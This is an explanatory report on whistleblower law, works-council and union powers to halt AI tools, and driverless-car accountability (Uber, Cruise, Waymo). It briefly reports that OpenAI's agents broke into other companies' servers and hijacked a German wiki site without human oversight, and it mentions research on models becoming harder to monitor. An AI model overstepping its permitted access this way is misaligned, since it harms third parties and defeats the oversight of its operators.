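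| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, former staff and others | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Internal channel, authorities, in some cases the public | Compensation, interim relief; the employer must justify its action |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors of any employer | A breach of federal law on AI, a substantial danger, or a security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

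SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only a few companies have reached. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

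Within those limits, the protection is strong. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

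New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on Section 740, the state's general whistleblower statute, which also protects some refusals. Section 740 arguably protects employees better than SB 53 does, because it covers staff outside the safety team and sets no minimum number of deaths.

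Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. The state's general Whistleblower Act applies to reports by employees. Lawmakers strengthened it in 2024 with amendments that took effect on 1 January 2025. The Act protects disclosures to a "supervisor" at an organisation under contract to the employer, but an outside evaluator would not normally qualify, because a supervisor must have authority to direct the employee's work or to correct the violation.

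Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Each member state applies the directive through its own law. A worker normally reports through her employer's internal channel, which every company with at least 50 workers must have, or goes straight to an authority. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, opened a tool for such reports in November 2025. A worker may go public if the authority has failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

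Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and House members introduced a matching bill. Congress has not passed the act, which will lapse if it is not passed before the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027. Under the act, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department took more than 180 days. She could not sign these rights away or lose them to a compulsory arbitration clause.

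### Is an outside evaluator a protected recipient?

Korbak and Balesni would probably satisfy the first of the four questions under SB 53. Wang might too, since she co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The subject of what they shared could also qualify, because agents that break into other companies' servers without human oversight are close to the cyberattacks SB 53 lists. The three would still have to connect what they shared to a danger on the scale the act requires.

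They would fail on the third question. METR and Greenblatt are neither officials nor OpenAI managers. The act also protects disclosures to a colleague with power to investigate, but that colleague must be a covered employee of the company. METR's staff were not, even though METR could fairly be described as acting as OpenAI's own investigator. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, reached the same conclusion when the news broke. Nolan quotes his view that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that the law probably shouldn't protect them.

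The other laws would not have helped much. New York law covers disclosures only to a supervisor or a public body. In Europe, a confidential message to Greenblatt would not count as an internal report, a report to an authority or a public disclosure. However, the directive lets an employer hire an outside party to run its internal channel, so if OpenAI had appointed METR to do that, a European employee who reported a breach to METR would have been protected. British law is more flexible. In limited circumstances it protects an employee who tells almost anyone, for example if she has already told her employer and the wider disclosure is reasonable.

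The researchers' own defence also fits these laws badly. They say they were doing authorised work, not that they exposed wrongdoing, so the dispute is about what OpenAI had authorised. Most American employers can lawfully dismiss an employee even if they are wrong about such a question. BART's engineers could at least point to warnings, while Wang's account of the email includes no warning about safety.

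Their best legal argument would concern what they said inside the company. Korbak studied why advanced models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni discussed the subject with board members and executives. California's general reporting statute protects employees who make reports even when reporting is part of their job. If either man told a manager about a danger or breach that these laws cover, and the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. Neither has publicly claimed to have made such a report. The two unnamed employees who warned executives before the attack would have a simpler case if OpenAI punished them for the warning.

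Researchers still at OpenAI can therefore be fairly sure that the law protects them if they report to Bonta's office, provided they reasonably believe that the information shows a danger or breach the act covers. An employee who sent the same information to a friend at an evaluator could lose her job. The office has an open lawsuit and an obvious use for the information, but it probably lacks METR's ability to tell a serious flaw in a monitoring system from a minor one.

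### The engineer at a company that only uses AI

SB 53 helps the hospital engineer even less. The hospital has trained no frontier model, so she isn't a covered employee. She fears that patients will miss chemotherapy sessions one at a time, while the act's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If the agent ran on an OpenAI model and a researcher at OpenAI learned that it often canceled the wrong appointments, SB 53 would not protect the researcher's report either, because the danger is too small. New York's and Illinois's new acts also regulate large developers, not hospitals.

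The older laws are more useful to her. In New York or Illinois, she could report a substantial and specific danger to patients without identifying a law that was broken. In California, Section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code bars hospitals from retaliating against any employee who complains about unsafe patient care. She may complain to the hospital, a government body, or an organisation that accredits or evaluates the hospital. If the hospital acts against her within 120 days of the complaint, a court presumes that the complaint was the reason unless the hospital rebuts this. The statute protects complaints but not refusals, so she would still be taking a risk if she declined to give the agent access.

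In Europe, the directive covers her as a worker, but her report must concern a breach of EU law. Most of the AI Act's duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. Once those duties take effect, deployers must assign trained people to oversee such a system and must suspend its use if it endangers anyone. A scheduling agent may not count as high-risk unless it decides who is eligible for care or ranks emergency patients. She might do better to report a breach of data protection law, which requires a hospital to keep patients' records accurate and secure.

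The federal bill would help her more than any of the state laws on frontier AI. It applies to employers in general, and it expressly covers a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from the deployment or use of AI. She could report the plan to her manager, a regulator or a member of Congress. The bill does not mention refusal, so it would not settle the dispute over the log-in.

Whistleblower laws for frontier developers leave many people unprotected. At OpenAI, a data-centre technician who finds a hole in the test environment may not count as someone responsible for the risk of safety incidents, and contractors are excluded because they are not employees. Most companies that adapt another developer's model for cars or insulin pumps will fall below the computing threshold, so the laws won't cover their workers. Outside evaluators such as METR's staff also have little protection,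 and OpenAI can decline to invite them back.

This narrow scope can be defended. A few companies build the models that could cause a catastrophe, and a short, strict law aimed at them is easier to pass and enforce than one that covers every office with a chatbot. Legislators may also have assumed that existing laws protect everyone else. For the hospital engineer, that assumption holds better in New York than in most places. In states that protect only reports of a broken law, she has little to report that would qualify, because few laws govern how a hospital may use an agent.

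### The case for keeping secrets

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its researchers tell outsiders. A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for the design of a leading model, and a description of the company's infrastructure could help someone steal the model. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom authorities accuse of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal. Conversations about the Hugging Face attack were especially sensitive because they would naturally cover weaknesses the company had not yet fixed.

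Good intentions don't remove that risk. Balesni says he took sensitive details out of his documents, but an alignment researcher may not know which detail a hacker still needs. If each employee decides alone what is safe to share, the company can't check those decisions, and disappearing messages leave it with no record. OpenAI's lawyers also had a legitimate interest in what he was discussing with other companies, because an agreement among competitors not to build a certain kind of model could breach antitrust law.

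Current and former employees of frontier AI companies answered part of this argument in June 2024, in an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They accepted that companies have trade secrets and that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. None of the laws on frontier AI includes such an organisation as a recipient.

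Disappearing messages are weaker evidence of guilt than they seem. They keep the company from reviewing a conversation, but they also keep a phone thief from reading it, and security-minded people often turn them on for everything. Secrecy can also harm the public. Nolan recounts that OpenAI knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had exposed it. The company has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

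Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law, is immune from liability. The secret stays protected because the recipient has to keep it too. Lawmakers could treat evaluators the same way by approving a short list of organisations that meet security standards and accept a duty of confidence, and then protecting employees who report dangers to them. California's hospital statute already treats accreditors roughly like this, although a hospital's secrets are less valuable than a frontier model's.

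If METR had been on the list, such a rule would have protected an employee who told it about a danger. The rule would not have protected Signal chats with a friend at an approved organisation unless the law covered informal contact, and OpenAI could reasonably insist on a secure channel that keeps a record. Korbak says his contact with METR was part of an official investigation, so he might have had little trouble using such a channel. The state would have to choose the organisations, because an evaluator that OpenAI can drop at any time has a reason to be careful with what an employee tells it.

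## Works councils and unions that delayed or limited AI

California's SB 53 may protect the job of a researcher who reports a danger, but the AI model can still be sold. In France, employees can sometimes get an AI tool switched off through their works council, an elected body, even if nobody thinks the tool is dangerous. Employers must seek the council's advice, and on some matters its consent, before changing how people work. American unions have no such standing right, but they can bargain for rules on AI, and in February 2026 nurses in New York won some by striking.

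### The halt at MetLife

In January 2024, MetLife Europe, an insurer near Paris, told its works council that it planned to introduce several applications that used AI, including the video generator Synthesia (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, 2025).

The council asked several times for a formal consultation, but the company replied that it only had to inform the council, not consult it. The law firm commentary *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* (CMS) reports that the council sued in June 2024 and the company opened a consultation on 26 September. But staff were already using the tools, so on 19 November the council asked the court to suspend them.

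The council relied on Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code, which requires employers to consult their works council on "the introduction of new technologies" and on major changes to health, safety or working conditions. A council can invoke the article without showing that a tool will hurt anyone.

The company argued that it was still testing the tools, but the judge disagreed because employees were using them in their real work. He considered this "a first implementation", not an experiment needed to prepare the company's proposal. He therefore ruled that going ahead before the council had given its opinion was a "manifestly unlawful disturbance", which is grounds for a French judge to order an urgent halt. On 14 February 2025 he suspended the tools until the consultation closed, set a penalty of €1,000 a day for breaches, and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages.

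The order had no end date, and nobody seems to have published when the consultation closed. French law normally gives a council one month, or two if it appoints an expert, and then treats silence as a negative opinion. MetLife argued that the two months had already run out. The judge rejected this because the council had applied to the court about a week before the deadline.

The council's opinion does not bind the employer, so once the council had given it, MetLife could lawfully have switched the tools back on unchanged.

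### Later French rulings

Other councils soon won similar cases. On 15 July 2025, a court in Créteil suspended generative AI tools at two magazine publishers owned by Infopro Digital. CMS's *L’IA suspendue* describes this as the first ruling on AI to rely expressly on the introduction of new technologies. A statement by the union SNJ, *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, emphasises the court's finding that such tools were likely to affect journalists' working conditions. In September a Paris judge sided with the central works council of the public broadcaster France Télévisions over two AI projects. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reviews this and other early victories.

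A lawsuit is sometimes enough to delay a program before the court rules. In September 2025, the central works council of CS Group France, a technology company, objected to two new programs for managing staff, and in November it sued. The company paused both programs while it waited for the decision (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026).

Councils don't always win. On 10 February 2026, a Paris judge ruled against a council that wanted to be consulted on Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the judge found that a chatbot that could help employees with some of their tasks was not an important enough project to require consultation. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*, which comments on a later order, argues that a tool's effects now matter more than the technology behind it.

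If that is right, the hospital's scheduling agent would be an easy case for a council at a private French hospital. It would take over work that clerks do now and leave them to fix its mistakes. The council could probably have it halted on those facts without mentioning patients.

### Germany's veto and the Hamburg case

German works councils have a stronger right, called co-determination, but it covers fewer subjects. On the matters listed in Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation board with a neutral chair, and the board's decision replaces the agreement. Until then the council can ask a court to stop the employer from going ahead.

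Section 87 covers technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. Germany's Federal Labour Court has long read this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Much office software records who did what and when, so this clause gives councils a say over it. The section also covers rules on employees' conduct, which Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work* discusses, and measures to protect their health at work.

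In January 2024, the works council of a global medical-technology manufacturer invoked these rights to seek a temporary injunction against employees' use of AI tools such as ChatGPT and against the company's guidelines on that use, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The company had published the guidelines on its intranet and let employees use the tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense.

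The Hamburg labour court refused the works council's request on 16 January. According to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), a German law firm's reading of the ruling, the deciding facts were that the employer supplied no AI system of its own and did not require anyone to use one. The employer could not monitor anyone, because any record of employees' questions was held by OpenAI and the employer could not see it. The court treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give without the works council's agreement. Schulke and Papke's *Germany*, written by lawyers at a firm that says it obtained the decision, presents the ruling as the first on the subject.

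The Hamburg council lost because of facts that would almost all be different under an AI mandate. An employer that requires the tool usually pays for the accounts, and it can't enforce a quota without counting each person's use. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent for monitoring like KPMG's usage dashboard and Accenture's weekly log-in counts. Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries from its count, and co-determination is one plausible reason. A German council might therefore be able to block a usage quota, but it could not stop the employer from merely recommending the tool.

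Since 2021, the Works Constitution Act has also mentioned AI by name. A council that has to assess AI may call in an expert without proving that it needs one. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the equivalent federal law for public employers has no such provisions, and that some observers want the legislature to add them.

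### When an American employer must bargain

An American private employer without a union generally has no duty to consult its staff about AI. If there is a union, the National Labor Relations Act requires the employer to bargain over wages, hours and other conditions of employment. The employer normally may not change these until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock.

Buying a new tool is not automatically a condition of employment. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company closing part of its business for purely economic reasons had to bargain over the effects on employees but not over the decision itself. Employers argue that the same applies to decisions to adopt technology. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the facts, but a union can normally insist on discussing effects such as layoffs, new duties and monitoring.

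A contract can also narrow the duty. In the *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Harvard rejected the union's proposed wording on AI. The memo lets Harvard use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns at a joint committee. In a parallel memo with another group of employees, Harvard promises to bargain over AI's effects only as far as federal law requires, and the union agreed to withdraw its AI proposals.

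Since 19 December 2025, New York law has barred local governments, school districts and the state and city universities from using AI in a way that displaces employees or transfers their existing duties, according to CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a union leaflet. If the scheduling agent were at one of the State University of New York's hospitals, the clerks there might be able to stop it from taking over their work. The engineer who feared for the patients would instead have to rely on Section 75-b of the Civil Service Law, the state's whistleblower statute for public employees.

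### The New York nurses' strike

On 12 January 2026, about 15,000 nurses in the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) went on strike at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals in New York City. Staffing and health benefits were major demands, and limits on AI were a newer one. The union's national parent argues that AI systems raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and give worse results for patients from poorer communities (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). In the parent union's survey of its members, many nurses disagreed with AI-written risk assessments and summaries for the next shift.

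Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai settled in the second week of February. Those at NewYork-Presbyterian voted down their first offer and stayed out until 21 February, 41 days after the strike began. The union counted the AI safeguards among its gains, and Fortune (2026) reported that they were the first in a NewYork-Presbyterian contract. The hospitals agreed to different terms:

- At Montefiore, nurses may use their clinical judgement to override AI decisions about patient care, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026). The hospital must also meet the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients.
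- At NewYork-Presbyterian, a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may follow her own judgement. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Schreiber (2026), in *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, writing for a socialist site hostile to the union, objected that this promises talks and protects no jobs.
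- Mount Sinai must notify the union before it introduces technology that affects nursing practice.

Before the strike, nurses at Northwell's South Shore hospital had won the right to review AI before the hospital uses it. Kane, the union's executive director, called this a first for nurses' contracts in the state. This right comes closest to what the hospital engineer needs because it applies before any patient is at risk.

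The override clause gives nurses a contractual right to disagree with the machine. A manager who disciplined a nurse for doing so would break the agreement, and the union could pursue the case through the contract's complaint procedure. Dr Pierce had no such protection when she objected to the saccharin formula. But nurses can override only the recommendations they see. The scheduling agent would cancel the chemotherapy appointment on its own, and the nurse on the ward might learn of it when the patient failed to arrive.

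### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The Montefiore clause was soon tested. Shortly after the strike, 12 nurses who made the case to insurers for covering patients' care had to start using software from Datavant. They thought it was there to clear the backlog from the strike, according to Prism (2026), but the hospital kept it after the backlog was gone. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* reported that on 28 May the hospital wrote to all 12 to say their jobs would end in 45 days.

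The union filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because Montefiore had not met with it first. The hospital called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. According to Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses*, Montefiore's executives also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. Datavant describes it as an AI platform on its website. In December the nurses filed a second grievance because they suspected that managers were doing some of the work, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). No ruling on either grievance has been reported.

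The hospital's defence is weak on safety grounds, whatever an arbitrator makes of the contract. If its executives don't know how the software works, they can't know which cases it is likely to get wrong. The dispute also suggests that unions should define the tools these clauses cover by their effect on the work, as the French judges increasingly do. Otherwise an employer can argue that a tool doesn't count as AI.

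The nurses' proposal covered both jobs and safety. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, asked Montefiore to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review", as quoted in NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026). The union fears that without a nurse's review the hospital will drop complicated cases and patients will go without surgery they need, but it has not shown that this has happened.

Other hospital unions are making similar demands. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

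### Does a halt won for other reasons protect the public?

Most of these rights depend on what AI does to employees.

| Who holds the right | What triggers it | What it allows | Is danger to the public enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French works council | New technology, or a major change to working conditions | A delay until the council has given its opinion | No |
| German works council | A system that can monitor staff, rules on conduct, or staff health | Withholding consent until a conciliation board decides | No |
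| US union without an AI clause | A change to employment conditions | Bargaining, often only over effects | No |
| Montefiore nurse | An AI decision about a patient's care | Following her own judgement | Yes, for that patient |

Works council law focuses on employees because they elect the council to represent them, and patients have no vote. Freshfields' *AI in the workplace* (2025) describes the European Parliament's call in November 2025 for a law with the same focus, covering AI in hiring, appraisal and the management of staff. French law does provide one right based on public danger. A council member who finds a serious risk to public health must alert the employer, who must examine it with them, but the alert does not halt the activity causing the risk.

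A halt won on other grounds can still make a system safer if someone uses the time well. A French works council can appoint an outside expert on new technology, largely at the employer's expense. The hospital engineer could give that expert her trial results, and a council member could present them to management. The member would face less risk than the engineer, because a French employer needs the labour inspectorate's permission to dismiss an elected council member. Amazon's employees asked in their open letter for influence over how their company uses AI, and French councils have some of that influence.

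The council could also spend the two months discussing the clerks' new hours. Management would then have consulted properly, but the agent could still go live with the same fault. The court's order did not lead to a safety test of MetLife's tools, and nobody had suggested they needed one.

Employees' interests may conflict with safety. After a wrong cancellation, an investigator would want a log showing what the agent proposed, who approved it and how long that person looked at it. A manager could use the same log to rank clerks by speed, so a German works council could reasonably refuse it. The council and the employer could agree to keep the log for investigating errors and bar managers from using it in appraisals. This would probably help patients too, since a clerk who knows her speed won't affect her appraisal has less reason to hurry.

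In this example, protecting jobs aligns more closely with safety. Clerks who want to keep their work will ask the hospital to have a person approve each cancellation, which the engineer also wants. But a clerk who approves 300 cancellations a day without reading them keeps her job without protecting anyone. If the agent became better than the clerks at both making cancellations and catching mistakes, the clerks would still have reason to oppose it, and delaying it would cause patients to miss treatment.

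### What the delay costs

Employers object, with some reason, that these powers delay useful tools. According to an employers' briefing on Mondaq, consultation may delay a French company's project by one month, or two if the council appoints an expert. German co-determination has no fixed deadline and can take longer. If an AI tool raises developers' output as much as He and colleagues found, even a two-month delay is a real loss. The problem is worst for small tools, because consulting on a program that saves ten people an hour a week may cost more than the program is worth.

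But MetLife caused much of its own delay. It told the council about the tools in January 2024 but didn't open the consultation until September, and by the following February a judge had halted their use. If it had opened the consultation in January, the two months would have ended by spring, and it could have gone ahead whatever the council thought. The Copilot ruling also shows that French courts don't require a consultation for every assistant, and the Hamburg company kept its ChatGPT guidelines.

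The evidence on the benefits of consultation is no better than the evidence on its costs. Nobody has compared AI tools that went through a works council with similar tools that did not, so it is unclear whether consultation catches errors or only postpones them. A two-month delay with no proven benefit is hard to defend on safety grounds for a writing assistant. The case for waiting is much stronger for the hospital's agent, because the month-long trial the engineer wants would fit inside the consultation without delaying the launch further.

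## Driverless cars: who was blamed and who ordered a halt

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can take a company's driverless cars off the road with one order and keep them off until the company has fixed the fault, while a French works council can hold up an AI tool for a month or two. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit in 2023 and barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. Arizona required no permit in 2018, when one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe. Five days before the crash, an Uber manager had warned executives about the test programme and asked them to cut it back.

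### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a testing-operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents" and that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. According to BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*, he described a car that had driven along a pavement for several metres, and complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. He blamed both the technology and the backup drivers, several of whom he thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained. He recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately.

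Federal investigators later counted only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in most of them another driver hit Uber's car. Miller may have counted every kind of damage, so the two figures are hard to compare.

It is also hard to say that the executives ignored Miller, because they had only five days to act on his email. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that Uber told Fortune its internal safety review had covered the email's contents. Miller left the company the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

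### Five seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit her at 39 miles an hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was the only person in the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

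- **5.6 seconds before impact,** the system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds before,** the system registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second at this point, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake hard for nothing. The backup driver was supposed to take over, but the system gave her no alert.
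- **0.2 seconds before,** the pause ended. The car could not avoid the crash within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.
- **0.02 seconds before,** Vasquez turned the wheel.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had switched it off during self-driving tests to prevent radar interference with its own system. Volvo's simulations suggested that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. After the crash, Uber solved the interference by changing the frequency of its own radar, and it left Volvo's system on.

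Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the drive, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed otherwise. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and, the NTSB concluded, would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The investigators therefore named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had no safety division. In the autumn of 2017 it had gone from two people per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, and although supervisors rarely watched the footage, between April 2017 and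 February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule that way.

Research on automation predicts this sort of lapse. People are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they do it less well as the machine becomes more reliable. According to the NTSB's vice chairman, Vasquez had completed the same trip 73 times.

### One conviction

Sheila Polk, a county prosecutor, took over the decision on whether to charge Uber because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a letter of 4 March, Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She sent Vasquez's case back to the local office and advised it to find out what a person in the driver's seat should have seen that night.

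That office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. The original charge carried at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to KTNV.

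### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside from the force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrowed the term to describe people who work with complex automated systems. When such a system fails, the human closest to it may take most of the moral and legal blame, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. The human then protects the technology, as a notice from the ethnographers' organisation EPIC puts it. This can happen without anyone planning it.

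Tempe fits Elish's argument in that dozens of decisions led to Herzberg's death, but the criminal courts punished only the person in the driver's seat. It fits less well on control. Vasquez didn't design the one-second pause, switch off Volvo's automatic braking or remove the second driver, but she did choose to watch television against a rule she had learned in training. Another driver might have looked up in time. Elish's argument still matters because Uber had hundreds of backup drivers and had caught 18 on their phones despite little checking, so it should have expected one of them to be looking down at the wrong moment. Vasquez seems to deserve some of the blame, but not all of it.

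Amazon similarly blamed the engineer who ran its coding agent with the phrase "user error", although the company did not name or prosecute anyone.

The safeguard the hospital engineer most wants could leave another worker with the blame, as happened to Vasquez. Suppose the manager agrees that a clerk must approve each cancellation the scheduling agent proposes. The agent is nearly always right, and the clerk approves 300 cancellations a day. When a wrong cancellation makes a chemotherapy patient miss treatment, the log will show the clerk's name beside it.

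Uber's changes after the crash suggest ways to help human reviewers catch errors rather than just take the blame for them. Uber went back to two people per car, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and limited drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The hospital could limit how many cancellations each clerk reviews and include a few deliberately wrong ones to see whether clerks catch them.

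### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the accident as a side-on collision, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet and severely injuring her, Fortune (2024) reported.

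Cruise briefed state, federal and city officials the next day. Some of its employees already knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who gave the briefings, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors. Cruise acknowledged in its summary of the firm's report that staff played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging but never pointed the dragging out. The DMV said the video it saw stopped before the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit.

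Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone had intended to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and a fixation on correcting early news stories that blamed the Cruise car instead of the human driver. Its report called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Smith (2024) also noted that Cruise did mention the dragging in its later 30-day federal report.

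The earlier omission led to a federal criminal charge and a $500,000 fine. In NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), a magazine article and not an ethics ruling, licensed engineer Steve Yates identifies two failures: the car moved off without detecting the woman beneath it, and Cruise's report to the regulator left out what the car's records showed. He argues that the duty to put public safety first now extends to such systems, and that engineers should insist that a system log what it decided and why. They should also write down any gap they find, so that the evidence exists if a regulator asks.

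Cruise had the evidence, though, and still didn't give the regulator a full account. A better fit is another rule in NSPE's code, which requires engineers to be truthful in professional reports and include all relevant information. Under that rule, an engineer who knew about the dragging and worked on the report owed the regulator a complete one. She should first have told the colleagues preparing it about the dragging. If they had still left it out, she would have had good grounds for going to the regulator herself. Like the hospital engineer, an unlicensed Cruise employee could not have lost a licence for staying silent.

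The Cruise car was empty, so it had no operator to blame as Vasquez was blamed. The nearest human was the driver who had hit the pedestrian first, and Cruise's efforts to shift attention to that driver resemble what Elish describes. They were partly justified, since the driver did cause the first impact, but the driver had nothing to do with the dragging. Most of the blame eventually fell on the company. Its chief executive and chief product officer resigned in November, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), and it later cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce. Most of those 900 people presumably had no part in the briefings. They lost their jobs because of the failure though nobody blamed them for it, a harm that Elish's idea doesn't cover.

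Prosecutors charged Cruise over its report, not over how its car had driven. Neither Uber nor Cruise faced a criminal charge for the design of its driving system. Civil claims for compensation follow different rules.

### Waymo's cars and the freeway order

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department acted because three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the company's cars kept entering work zones despite its corrective steps. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard" because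 people work in those zones.

The order changed both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It remains in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, though no regulator there had ordered it to. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second freeway halt of the year. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

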